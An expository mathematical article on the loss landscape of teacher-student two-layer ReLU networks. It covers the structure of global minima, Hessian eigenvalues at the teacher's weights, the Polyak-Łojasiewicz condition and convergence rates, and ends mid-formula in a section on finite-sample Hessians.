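# The loss near global minima of teacher-student two-layer networks: Hessian positivity, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and where they fail

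## The teacher-student problem and what can be asked of a loss near its minimum

In a teacher-student problem, a neural network called the student is trained to match the outputs of a fixed network called the teacher. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss, which here is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs.

This artificial setup is useful because the lowest possible loss is known. In ordinary training nobody knows that value or which parameters would reach it, so a run that stalls at a loss of 0.03 may have found the best fit or got stuck. A student with at least as many neurons as its teacher can copy the teacher, so its lowest possible loss is exactly zero, and one can write down parameters that attain it. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) relies on this when it counts a run as having reached a global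 minimum only if the loss falls below 10^-18, and counts higher values as local minima.

Because the minimum is known, one can study exactly whether the loss around it curves upwards in every direction and how quickly gradient descent converges once it is close. When student and teacher have equal widths, the loss curves upwards in every direction under mild conditions, and gradient descent converges exponentially fast once it is close, but adding one neuron to the student can destroy both properties.

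Whether training gets close to a global minimum is a separate question. The loss also has local minima, where it is lower than at all nearby points but still above zero. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) groups the local minima of a two-layer student into families by how many student neurons point against the teacher's.

### The two networks and their loss

A neuron takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and forms the weighted sum w·x, where the vector w holds the neuron's weights. It then applies a fixed function to the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one half of the input space and grows linearly across the other half. In the simplest two-layer network the second layer only adds up the neurons' outputs, so a teacher with neurons v_1, …, v_k and a student with neurons w_1, …, w_m compute

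teacher(x) = ReLU(v_1·x) + … + ReLU(v_k·x)

student(x) = ReLU(w_1·x) + … + ReLU(w_m·x).

The case m = k goes by the name of exact parameterisation, and m > k is over-parameterisation. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution: each coordinate is an independent draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The population loss averages over that whole distribution,

L(w) = ½ E[(student(x) − teacher(x))²],

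where E denotes the average. The empirical loss replaces it with an average over N sampled inputs. Working with the population loss amounts to having unlimited data, so whatever difficulty remains comes from the shape of the loss and not from sampling.

Gaussian inputs also make the average computable by hand. For two vectors w and v at an angle θ,

E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)] = ‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

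and multiplying out the square turns L into a finite sum of such terms, one for each pair of neurons. Take one student neuron and one teacher neuron, both of length 1. The loss is then ½ − (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π. It equals 0 when they coincide, about 0.34 at a right angle and 0.5 when they point in opposite directions, and for small angles it behaves like θ²/4.

The gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives of L with respect to all md weights. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, and gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w), is the limit of infinitely small steps. The Hessian H is the md × md matrix of second derivatives. For a direction u of length 1, u·Hu is the curvature of the loss along u, and the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H are the largest and smallest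 such curvatures. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so to second order, the Hessian determines how the loss changes nearby.

For the ReLU problem both have closed forms. The gradient with respect to the student neuron w_i is

For a student network Σ_i max(0, w_i·x) and a teacher network Σ_j max(0, v_j·x) with standard Gaussian inputs x, the gradient of the loss (half the expected squared difference between their outputs) with respect to a nonzero student weight vector w_i is ½ w_i + Σ_{j≠i} g(w_i, w_j) − Σ_j g(w_i, v_j), with g(w, v) = (‖v‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖ + (π − θ) v) / 2π, where θ is the angle between w and v.

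A descent step therefore pulls w_i towards the teacher neurons and pushes it away from the other student neurons. The term w/‖w‖ has no value at w = 0, and this is the only trouble spot. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that L is twice continuously differentiable wherever no student neuron is zero, even if some neurons are parallel. (They write the loss without the factor ½, but their gradient and Hessian formulas include it.)

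### Where the global minima lie

Reordering the neurons of a ReLU network doesn't change its output. Neither does splitting a neuron v into αv and (1 − α)v for any α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for every α ≥ 0. Safran and colleagues showed that when the teacher neurons are orthonormal, which requires d ≥ k, these two operations produce every global minimum from the teacher network. At a global minimum, each student neuron is therefore a non-negative multiple of one teacher neuron, and the coefficients for each teacher neuron add up to 1.

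Both networks are continuous, and a Gaussian gives every open region positive probability, so if the loss is zero, the networks agree at every input. The proof uses this agreement at only a few well-chosen inputs. In suitable coordinates, the teacher neurons lie along the first k axes, e_1 to e_k.

- At the input −e_j the teacher outputs 0. A student neuron with a negative jth coordinate would output something positive there, and no other neuron could cancel it, because ReLU outputs are never negative. So no student neuron has a negative coordinate. (If d > k, the teacher also outputs 0 at e_j for each j beyond k, and the students' coordinates along those axes must vanish.)
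- At e_j, for j up to k, the teacher outputs 1, so the jth coordinates of the student neurons sum to 1.
- Suppose one student neuron had two positive coordinates, p along e_1 and q along e_2. At the input e_1 − (p/q) e_2 the teacher still outputs 1. That student neuron outputs zero, since p − q(p/q) = 0, and the others contribute at most their own first coordinates, so the student's total is at most 1 − p. The mismatch rules such a neuron out.

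Every student neuron thus lies along a single axis.

With m = k, each teacher neuron has exactly one student neuron on top of it. The global minima are k! isolated points, one for each way of matching students to teachers. With m = k + 1, two students have to share a teacher neuron, for instance

w_k = α v_k and w_{k+1} = (1 − α) v_k, for any α from 0 to 1,

and the isolated points give way to line segments. There are k! · k(k + 1)/2 of them, counting the choices of shared teacher neuron and of the students that share it. At the end of a segment one student neuron has shrunk to zero and could regrow along any of the k teacher neurons, so k segments meet there. For k = 3, six separate points become a connected web of 36 segments. Each further student neuron adds a dimension: the set of minima has dimension m − k. The endpoints are also where the gradient formula breaks down, so local analysis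 concentrates on minima at which every student neuron has positive length.

Sliding along a segment moves the two students that share a teacher neuron by equal and opposite amounts. More generally, a cancelling perturbation moves the students that share one teacher neuron by any amounts that sum to zero. Such a move does not change the loss if it is along the teacher neuron. If it is perpendicular, the two students tilt to opposite sides of the teacher neuron, their outputs no longer add up exactly to its output, and the loss rises slightly. These perpendicular moves cause the difficulties with extra neurons.

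All the minima so far are aligned, meaning that every nonzero student neuron is a positive multiple of some teacher neuron. With other teachers, the minima need not be aligned. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, pointed out that ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Reversing every teacher neuron therefore changes the output by −(v_1 + … + v_k)·x, which is zero for all x if the teacher neurons sum to zero, as three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another do. At x = v_1, for example, the original network outputs 1 + 0 + 0 and the reversed one outputs 0 + ½ + ½. A student that copies the reversed network has zero loss, but each of its neurons is 60 degrees from the nearest teacher neuron.

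For this teacher the equal-width problem has twelve global minima instead of six. Each neuron creases the output along the line where it switches on, so each of the three student neurons must reproduce one of the teacher's creases at the right strength. That fixes each student neuron up to its sign. Reversing one or two of them would add a nonzero linear function, but reversing all three leaves the output unchanged because the teacher's weight vectors sum to zero. Orthonormal vectors cannot sum to zero, so the problem does not arise in the theorem of Safran and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues avoided it by replacing ReLU with the absolute value, for which a zero-loss student must match the teacher's directions up to sign, as long as the teacher neurons point in distinct directions. They also multiplied each student neuron's output by its length to keep the loss smooth near zero. Results about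 their network do not automatically carry over to the plain ReLU sum.

### Convexity and its substitutes

A function is convex on a region if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues there, and strongly convex if all the eigenvalues are at least some constant μ > 0 throughout the region. The eigenvalues vary continuously with the weights, so if they are all positive at a minimum, the loss is strongly convex in some neighbourhood of it, though this does not determine the neighbourhood's size. For k ≥ 2 the teacher-student loss cannot be convex everywhere, because it has separated minima with higher loss between them, but it can still be strongly convex near an isolated minimum.

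With extra neurons, the loss cannot be strongly convex near any minimum, because the curvature along a segment of minima is zero. It could in principle still be convex. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, gave a general reason to expect that it is not when a model has more parameters than training examples. The exact fits then typically form a curved surface. Convexity would force the loss to be zero at the midpoint between any two nearby points on this surface, but the midpoint lies off the surface, where the loss is positive. This argument does not apply to the interior of the segments described here, which are straight, so convexity near an orthonormal teacher needs a separate calculation.

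Gradient descent does not need upward curvature in every direction. It is enough that the gradient keeps pointing away from the minimum it should reach. One-point strong convexity with respect to a minimum u asks for exactly this: at every nearby w,

∇L(w)·(w − u) ≥ μ ‖w − u‖².

If the condition holds, the squared distance ‖w − u‖² changes under gradient flow at the rate −2∇L(w)·(w − u), which is at most −2μ‖w − u‖², so the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(-μt). The condition allows negative curvature in directions other than w − u, but it rules out a second minimum nearby, because the gradient would vanish there while μ‖w − u‖² would stay positive. It therefore fails trivially on a segment of minima. Safran and colleagues also asked whether it holds in a restricted neighbourhood, where each student neuron may move only perpendicular to its own position at the minimum, which excludes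 movement along the segment.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition drops the reference to a particular minimum. For a function f with lowest value f_min it requires

½ ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μ (f(w) − f_min)

throughout a region, with μ > 0. In words, the slope may vanish only as fast as the square root of the remaining loss. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, traced the condition to a 1963 paper by Boris Polyak and gave a two-line proof of what it buys. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a descent step of size 1/β lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/2β. By the PL condition that is at least a fraction μ/β of the excess f − f_min. So every step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − μ/β, which is exponential decay. (The optimisation literature calls it linear convergence.) Liu and colleagues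 use a variant, PL\*, for losses whose minimum is zero, and leave out the factor ½, so their constant is twice the one here.

A function can satisfy the PL condition without being convex. Karimi and colleagues give the example f(x) = x² + 3 sin²(x). Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos(2x), falls to −4 at x = π/2, but its slope is zero only at x = 0, and the PL condition holds on the whole real line with μ = 1/32. Strong convexity holds only between about −0.95 and 0.95.

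The PL condition can also hold when the minima form a whole line, as in the teacher-student problem with one-dimensional inputs (d = 1), one teacher neuron v = 1 and two positive student neurons. The student computes (w_1 + w_2) ReLU(x), the loss is ¼(w_1 + w_2 − 1)², and ‖∇L‖² = 2L. The PL condition therefore holds with μ = 1, and the loss is even convex. In one dimension, two positive student neurons always point in the same direction, so no small change to the weights can create an angle between them.

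Karimi and colleagues also ordered these conditions by strength. For functions whose gradient changes at a bounded rate, strong convexity and one-point strong convexity measured from the nearest minimum each imply the PL condition. The PL condition in turn implies quadratic growth, meaning that the excess loss is at least a constant times the squared distance to the nearest minimum. So if the loss grows only like the cube of the distance in some direction away from the set of minima, the PL condition cannot hold there.

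### From the gradient exponent to the rate

Safran and colleagues illustrate the over-parameterised case with f(x, y) = x²y², which is zero on both axes. Near the point (0, 1) the minima form a straight line, but f is not convex there because the determinant of its Hessian is −12x²y², which is negative everywhere off the axes. The squared gradient norm is 4(x² + y²) f, so the PL condition holds close to (0, 1). It fails at the origin, where the two lines of minima cross, because the factor x² + y² tends to zero. The gradient norm near the origin is still at least 2√2 · f^(3/4), since x² + y² ≥ 2|xy| = 2√f.

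This is a case of the general gradient inequality,

‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ c (f(w) − f_min)^a,

with a constant c > 0 and a gradient exponent a. At a = 1/2 it is the PL condition, with c² = 2μ. Once the excess loss is below 1, a larger a makes a weaker demand. For f(x) = |x|^p with p > 1 the slope is p|x|^(p−1), which equals p f^(1 − 1/p), so a = 1 − 1/p. *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (2026) gives the same form as the typical one, with p the order to which the function vanishes. Conventions differ, however: *Exponential convergence of Sobolev gradient descent for a class of nonlinear eigenproblems* (2019) assigns the value 1/p to the same function.

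Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved in 1963 that a real-analytic function, one that equals its power series locally, satisfies the inequality near any critical point for some a with 1/2 ≤ a < 1. The ReLU population loss is not analytic at its minima, so the theorem does not apply to it there. The closed form for a pair of neurons contains a term proportional to θ³ for small θ, and θ is an unsigned angle, which has a kink at zero as |x| does. Even where the theorem applies, it does not give a, c or the size of the region, and the rate of convergence depends on all three.

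The rate follows from the inequality in a few lines. Write E(t) for the excess loss at time t under gradient flow. By the chain rule,

dE/dt = −‖∇f‖² ≤ −c² E^(2a).

For a = 1/2 the right-hand side is −c²E, and E decays at least as fast as e^(−c²t). For larger a, consider E^(−(2a−1)), which grows as E shrinks. Its time derivative is −(2a − 1) E^(−2a) dE/dt, which is at least (2a − 1)c². Integrating from time 0 gives

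E(t) ≤ (E(0)^(−(2a−1)) + (2a − 1) c² t)^(−1/(2a−1)),

so the loss is at most of order t^(-1/(2a-1)). Lam (2026), in *Semistability and asymptotics of geometric flows*, states this rate for analytic functions with a strictly between 1/2 and 1, together with a companion for the weights: their distance from the limit is at most of order t^(-(1-a)/(2a-1)). That bound comes from the same kind of step. The quantity E^(1−a) falls at a rate of at least (1 − a)c times the speed ‖∇f‖ at which the weights move, so the path still to be travelled is no longer than E^(1−a)/((1 − a)c).

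| Gradient exponent a | Function with this exponent | Bound on the loss | Bound on the distance to the limit | Time to go from loss 1 to 10^-18, if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (PL) | x² | exponential decay | exponential decay | about 41 |
| 2/3 | x³ for x ≥ 0 | t^-3 | t^-1 | 3 × 10^6 |
| 3/4 | x⁴ | t^-2 | t^-1/2 | 2 × 10^9 |
| 1 | e^-x | t^-1 | none | 10^18 |

The last column uses the threshold from *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* and shows how much the exponent matters. At a = 1, the inequality no longer guarantees that the weights converge. For example, under gradient flow on e^-x, the loss falls like 1/t while x grows without bound, like log t.

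Three of the four rows occur in teacher-student problems. When the student and teacher have equal widths, a = 1/2 holds near the minimum. When the student has more neurons than the teacher, Zhou and colleagues proved the inequality with a = 1 for their absolute-value network, and *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) improved the exponent to 2/3 for a single ReLU teacher neuron.

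A gradient inequality limits how slow gradient flow can be, but it cannot show that the flow is slow. If the PL condition fails at certain points near a minimum, this doesn't slow training unless training passes close to them, so a claim of slow convergence needs a lower bound on the loss along actual trajectories. Even a slow rate proven for gradient flow may not apply to other algorithms. For example, the loss for fitting an over-parameterised Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell curves with more components than the data require) satisfies the same inequality with an exponent other than 1/2. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) recovers a nearly exponential rate by mixing ordinary gradient steps with occasional steps whose length is set by Polyak's rule.

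## Equal widths: computing the Hessian at the teacher's weights

When student and teacher have the same number of neurons, the loss curves upwards in every direction at a global minimum if no two neurons switch on across the same hyperplane. The proof is short because the Hessian takes a special form wherever the loss is zero.

### The Hessian at zero loss

Write σ for the activation function and r(x) for the error, student(x) − teacher(x). Differentiating L = ½ E[r²] with respect to the student neuron w_i gives E[r(x) σ'(w_i·x) x]. For ReLU, σ'(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. A second derivative, with respect to w_j, gives the d × d block of the Hessian that couples neurons i and j:

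H_ij = E[σ'(w_i·x) σ'(w_j·x) xxᵀ], plus E[r(x) σ''(w_i·x) xxᵀ] if i = j,

where xxᵀ is the matrix with entries x_a x_b. For ReLU, σ'' is a spike at zero, so the extra term averages the error over the hyperplane w_i·x = 0, where the neuron switches on. At a global minimum the error is zero everywhere and this term vanishes.

The first term alone makes H a Gram matrix, which is a table of inner products between functions, with E[fg] as the inner product of f and g. The functions are σ'(w_i·x)x_a, one for each neuron i and each input coordinate a, so there are kd of them. If each neuron w_i moves in a direction u_i, the curvature along that movement is

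u·Hu = E[(σ'(w_1·x) u_1·x + … + σ'(w_k·x) u_k·x)²].

The expression inside the square is the first-order change in the student's output. The average of its square is never negative, and is zero only if the change vanishes for almost every input. So at w_i = v_i, H is positive definite exactly when the kd functions σ'(v_i·x)x_a are linearly independent.

If two student neurons point in the same direction, they contribute the same functions, so the Hessian is singular. When the student has more neurons than the teacher, this happens at every aligned minimum without zero neurons. If the loss is computed on N samples instead of the whole distribution, the Hessian has rank at most N.

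### Distinct hyperplanes are enough

Take ReLU neurons in two or more dimensions whose hyperplanes v_i·x = 0 are all different. Suppose some movement u_1, …, u_k leaves the output unchanged to first order, so that

S(x) = (sum of u_i·x over the neurons that are active at x)

is zero for almost every x. Choose a point on the first hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Such a point exists, because the other hyperplanes meet the first in finitely many lower-dimensional slices, and these cannot cover it.

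In a small enough ball around this point, only neuron 1 switches. On its inactive side, S(x) equals some linear function A·x, and on its active side, S(x) equals (A + u_1)·x. A linear function that vanishes on an open set is zero everywhere, so A = 0 and A + u_1 = 0, which gives u_1 = 0. The same argument at the other hyperplanes gives u_i = 0 for every i, so the functions are independent and the Hessian is positive definite.

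Zhou and colleagues use a quantitative version of this idea. They measure the error with a test function that is zero outside a thin slab around one teacher neuron's hyperplane. Inside the slab, every neuron whose hyperplane lies elsewhere is nearly linear.

The argument also applies to non-orthogonal teachers and to minima that are not aligned. For example, if the teacher's neurons are three unit vectors at 120 degrees in a plane, their hyperplanes are all different, so the loss curves upwards in every direction at all twelve global minima, including the six at which the student copies the reversed teacher. The two kinds of minimum have the same Hessian, because reversing every neuron has the same effect on the Gram matrix as replacing x by −x, which leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged.

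For ReLU, requiring distinct hyperplanes is slightly stronger than necessary. The neurons v and −v share a hyperplane, but they are active on opposite sides of it, so their functions are independent. One such pair in the teacher leaves the Hessian positive definite. If there are two pairs, moving both neurons of one pair by u changes the output by u·x on both sides of their hyperplane, and moving both neurons of the other pair by −u cancels the change. This holds for any u, so the Hessian has at least d independent directions of zero curvature.

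### Two orthonormal neurons

The smallest interesting case has k = d = 2 and teacher neurons e_1 and e_2. Neuron 1 is active on the half of the input space where x_1 > 0, so the diagonal block E[xxᵀ; x_1 > 0] is I/2. The other diagonal block is also I/2.

The off-diagonal block averages over the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. Its diagonal entries are E[x_1²; x_1 > 0] times the probability that x_2 > 0, or ½ × ½ = 1/4. Its off-diagonal entries are E[x_1; x_1 > 0] · E[x_2; x_2 > 0] = (1/√(2π))² = 1/(2π). Call this block B:

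B = [1/4, 1/(2π); 1/(2π), 1/4],

with a semicolon between the rows. It has eigenvalue 1/4 + 1/(2π) along (1, 1) and 1/4 − 1/(2π) along (1, −1). If both neurons move by the same vector, an eigenvector of B, the full Hessian multiplies the movement by ½ plus the eigenvalue of B. If they move by opposite vectors, the factor is ½ minus that eigenvalue. This gives the whole spectrum:

| Movement of neuron 1 | Movement of neuron 2 | Eigenvalue | Value |
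|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3/4 + 1/(2π) | 0.909 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3/4 − 1/(2π) | 0.591 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 1/4 + 1/(2π) | 0.409 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1/4 − 1/(2π) | 0.091 |

In the softest direction, neuron 1 grows and turns towards neuron 2, while neuron 2 shrinks and turns away. The two changes cancel exactly in the quadrant where both neurons are active and have no effect where both are inactive. The movement therefore affects the loss only in the other two quadrants, where x_1 and x_2 have opposite signs and partly cancel in the sum x_1 + x_2.

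Safran and colleagues proved that for any number of orthonormal teacher neurons, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a global minimum is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π). They split the Hessian into two matrices. The first has blocks I/2 on the diagonal and I/4 elsewhere, and its smallest eigenvalue is 1/4. The second contains the 1/(2π) entries, and its smallest eigenvalue is −1/(2π). Adding these two eigenvalues gives the bound.

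The two-neuron case attains this bound, so the constant cannot be improved, although they write in their proof that the smallest eigenvalue is strictly greater. Their inequality also holds for the loss without the factor ½, but every eigenvalue is then twice as large, and the smallest is ½ − 1/π, about 0.18.

### Any number of orthonormal neurons

The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian does not change as the network grows. For any two of the k orthonormal teacher neurons, v_i and v_j, there is a direction that moves student i by v_i + v_j, student j by −(v_i + v_j), and no other student. Multiplying by the Hessian blocks shows that this direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091 for every k. Each pair gives one such direction, so there are k(k − 1)/2 independent directions with this curvature.

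Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, used symmetry to work out the rest of the spectrum for k = d ≥ 6. If teacher neuron i lies along axis i, then renumbering the neurons and the coordinates by the same permutation changes neither the teacher nor the loss, so the Hessian must commute with all k! renumberings. They write a change in the student's weights as a k × k matrix with one row per neuron. They then use representation theory, the study of how symmetries act on vector spaces, to split the space of these matrices into seven subspaces. Every renumbering maps each subspace to itself, and none of the seven can be split into smaller subspaces with this property.

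Two of the pieces, the antisymmetric matrices with zero row sums and the symmetric matrices with zero row sums and a zero diagonal, occur only once. On each of these, the Hessian multiplies every matrix by the same number, which we can find by applying the Hessian to any one nonzero matrix in the piece and comparing one nonzero entry before and after. The other five pieces are three copies of a (k − 1)-dimensional piece and two copies of a one-dimensional piece, which leave a 3 × 3 and a 2 × 2 matrix to diagonalise. The Hessian therefore has at most seven distinct eigenvalues among its k², however large k is. At the teacher's weights, two of the seven coincide.

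| Eigenvalue, up to terms of order 1/k where marked ≈ | Number of directions | Value at k = 100 | Number at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 − 1/(2π) | k(k − 1)/2 | 0.091 | 4,950 |
| 1/4 + 1/(2π) | k(k − 3)/2 | 0.409 | 4,850 |
| ≈ 1/4 | k − 1 | 0.25 | 99 |
| ≈ (k + 1)/4 | k − 1 | 25.2 | 99 |
| ≈ k/(2π) − 0.35 | 1 | 15.6 | 1 |
| ≈ k/4 + 0.85 | 1 | 25.8 | 1 |

The large eigenvalues come from moving all the neurons together. If every neuron shifts by the same vector c, about half of them are active at a typical input, so the output changes by roughly (k/2) c·x. The average square of this change is k²‖c‖²/4. Dividing by the squared length of the movement, k‖c‖², gives a curvature of about k/4, and there are k such directions. If instead every neuron lengthens by the same factor, the changes in their outputs are all nonnegative and add up, giving a curvature of about k/(2π).

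No eigenvalue falls below 0.091. Arjevani and Field describe the bulk of the spectrum as concentrated near zero, which is true only relative to the few eigenvalues that grow with k. If the inputs have more dimensions than there are teacher neurons, each extra dimension adds k − 1 eigenvalues of 1/4 and one of (k + 1)/4, so the smallest eigenvalue stays the same.

The growing eigenvalues slow down gradient descent. The guaranteed progress per step depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. This ratio grows in proportion to k and is 10 for two neurons and about 284 for a hundred. Under gradient flow, which has no step size, the loss eventually falls roughly like e^(-0.18t) or faster, regardless of k.

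A critical point with a positive definite Hessian is a strict local minimum, but not necessarily a global one. Arjevani and Field applied the same method to three families of local minima with positive loss. In the type A family, the loss tends to ½ − 1/π, about 0.18, as k grows, yet every Hessian eigenvalue is within order 1/√k of the spectrum at the teacher's weights. In type II, the loss falls like 0.30/k, and all but order k of the k² eigenvalues agree with those at the teacher's weights to the same accuracy. In a wide network, it is therefore hard to tell a good minimum from a bad one by the eigenvalues alone. This counts against explaining a minimum's quality by its flatness, at least in this model and with flatness measured by the Hessian spectrum.

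### Nearly parallel teachers and other activations

The condition on hyperplanes guarantees a positive smallest eigenvalue, but it may be tiny. For two unit teacher neurons at an angle θ, both neurons are active in a wedge of angle π − θ. The calculation for the right angle carries over, with the bisector of the two neurons in the role of (1, 1). The smallest eigenvalue is

(θ − sin θ)/(2π),

which equals 1/4 − 1/(2π) at 90 degrees and behaves like θ³/(12π) for small angles. It is 0.029 at 60 degrees, 0.0038 at 30 degrees and 0.00014 at 10 degrees. Near the minimum, gradient flow in the softest direction is therefore about 650 times slower at 10 degrees than at 90.

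The corresponding movement lengthens one neuron and shortens the other along their common bisector. When the neurons are nearly parallel, this almost amounts to transferring length from one to the other. The output changes only at inputs where exactly one neuron is active. Those inputs fill two wedges of angle θ, which gives one factor of θ in the curvature. They are also nearly perpendicular to the bisector, so the change in output there is of order θ, and squaring it gives the other two factors. Tilting the neurons in opposite directions produces a larger curvature, proportional to θ.

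For two ReLU neurons, angles beyond 90 degrees increase the smallest eigenvalue, up to ½ for opposite neurons. With the absolute value as activation, v and −v give the same neuron, so the relevant angle is between the lines spanned by the two weight vectors and never exceeds 90 degrees.

Zhou and colleagues proved that, for absolute-value neurons, if every two of the k teacher neurons (r in their notation) are at an angle of at least Δ, ignoring signs, then the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is at least of order Δ³/k³. They multiply each student neuron's output by the neuron's length, so the Hessian of their loss differs from this Gram matrix by factors that depend on the lengths of the teacher neurons, but these factors cannot make the Hessian singular.

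The two-neuron case shows that the cube of the angle is unavoidable. For absolute-value neurons the smallest eigenvalue is 2(θ − sin θ)/π, four times the ReLU value, and it again shrinks like θ³. The factor 1/k³ is included so that the bound covers every arrangement with separation Δ. It is unnecessary for orthonormal absolute-value neurons, whose smallest eigenvalue is 1 − 2/π, about 0.36, for every k ≥ 2.

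All of this depends on the activation having a kink. If σ(z) = z, σ' is 1 everywhere and every neuron contributes the same d functions x_1, …, x_d. The output depends only on the sum of the neurons, so the Hessian has (k − 1)d directions of zero curvature, however far apart the teacher neurons are.

If σ(z) = z², neuron i contributes the functions 2(v_i·x)x_a. Moving neuron 1 along v_2 and neuron 2 along −v_1 changes the output, to first order, by 2(v_1·x)(v_2·x) − 2(v_2·x)(v_1·x) = 0, so the Hessian is singular for every k ≥ 2. This happens because the output depends on the neurons only through the matrix v_1v_1ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ, and rotating the neurons into one another leaves this matrix unchanged.

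Other polynomials fail for large enough k because the functions σ'(v_i·x)x_a are polynomials of bounded degree in d variables, and only a limited number of those can be linearly independent. ReLU has no such limit because each new hyperplane adds a jump that the other neurons cannot reproduce.

### How far the positive curvature extends

By continuity, the bound of Safran and colleagues implies that the loss is strongly convex near the minimum, with any constant below 1/4 − 1/(2π), but it does not give the size of the neighbourhood. Away from the minimum, the error r(x) is no longer zero, so the Hessian also includes the term with σ''. The Gram part of the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature must come from the σ'' term.

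For a single neuron one can compute the region exactly. With one teacher neuron of length 1 and one student neuron w at an angle θ to it, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian in two or more dimensions is

½ − sin θ/(π‖w‖).

With one neuron, the Hessian is positive definite exactly when ‖w‖ > (2/π) sin θ. In a plane, this excludes two discs of diameter 2/π that touch at the origin, one on each side of the line through the teacher neuron. The nearest excluded point is about 0.73 from the teacher, so the Hessian is positive definite throughout any ball around the teacher with a smaller radius. With more neurons, the blocks of the Hessian interact, and the region where it is positive definite has no comparably simple description.

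Li and Yuan (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, proved a result over an explicit region for k = d, but with one-point strong convexity in place of strong convexity. Their student neurons are e_i + w_i and their teacher neurons e_i + w_i*, so both networks are perturbations of an orthonormal one. They collect the offsets w_i into a matrix W, do the same for the teacher, and assume that

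- each matrix has spectral norm at most 1/100, meaning that it stretches no vector by more than that factor, and
- the total length of the student neurons differs from that of the teacher neurons by at most 0.1.

The gradient at the student then has a component away from the teacher of at least 0.03 times the distance between them. Their gradient formula gives 2π times the gradient of the halved loss, so the constant is about 0.005 in the units used here. The Hessian's exact smallest eigenvalue at orthonormal teachers is 19 times as large. Most of this gap arises because the proof expands the angles between neurons around 90 degrees and bounds the correction terms one by one. However, the proof gives an explicit region where the bound holds, and it also covers teachers that are not quite orthonormal.

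The condition on total length is essential when there are many neurons. The average output of a ReLU neuron is its length divided by √(2π), so many small length errors of the same sign add up to a large error in the network's average output, which can dominate the gradient. Suppose the teacher neurons are orthonormal, and each student neuron tilts sideways from its teacher by a small amount a and shrinks by ¾a² along its teacher's direction. Its length is then about 1 − a²/4, so the total length is too small by about ka²/4. Gradient descent corrects this by lengthening every neuron in its current direction, which moves each one further from its teacher.

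This effect adds about −k²a⁴/(32π) to ∇L·(w − v), the left-hand side of the one-point inequality. If the tilts are otherwise unrelated and sum to zero, ordinary curvature adds about ka²/4. In a wide network, the negative term is therefore larger in magnitude than the positive one once the Euclidean distance √k·a exceeds about 5, however small the individual tilts are.

Li and Yuan built a numerical example of this failure with 1,500 neurons, an orthonormal teacher and a student whose weights differed from the teacher's by about 5 in Euclidean norm and about 0.15 in spectral norm. The teacher's weights have a Euclidean norm of about 39. At the start, the negative gradient pointed away from the teacher. After about 15 steps of stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of inputs), most of the error in total length was gone and the negative gradient pointed towards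 the teacher, although the distance to the teacher had hardly changed. Strong convexity in a ball around the teacher would imply the one-point inequality throughout that ball, so no such ball can reach as far as this student.

The failure does not prevent convergence. Li and Yuan proved that for d ≥ 100 and sufficiently small initial offsets, stochastic gradient descent first shrinks the length gap and then enters the region where the one-point inequality holds. The basin of attraction appears to be much larger than their theorem guarantees. In a simulation with 100 inputs and offsets of spectral norm about 0.6, roughly sixty times the limit in the proof, all five runs converged to the teacher.

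Nearly parallel teacher neurons make it harder to guarantee a neighbourhood of useful size. The usual method bounds how much the Hessian can change and sets the radius where that change could cancel the smallest eigenvalue. For two teacher neurons 10 degrees apart, that eigenvalue is 0.00014. Tilting one student neuron by an angle φ can lower the curvature in some direction by about sin φ/π, which reaches 0.00014 at a tilt of only 0.025 degrees. The true neighbourhood may be much larger, because the direction that loses curvature need not be the one with the smallest eigenvalue, but the eigenvalues at the minimum are not enough to determine whether it is.

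## Equal widths with finite data

Training minimises the empirical loss, whose Hessian is an average over N samples. With enough samples this average is close to the population Hessian, and a matrix close enough to a positive definite one is itself positive definite. In 2017 and 2018, three groups worked out how many samples are enough and how close to the teacher the student must start.

### From the population Hessian to N samples

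Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, compared the two Hessians directly. Put the teacher's weight vectors into the columns of a matrix V and the student's into W, and write H for the population Hessian and Ĥ for the empirical one. Then

smallest eigenvalue of Ĥ(W) ≥ smallest eigenvalue of H(V) − ‖Ĥ(W) − H(V)‖,

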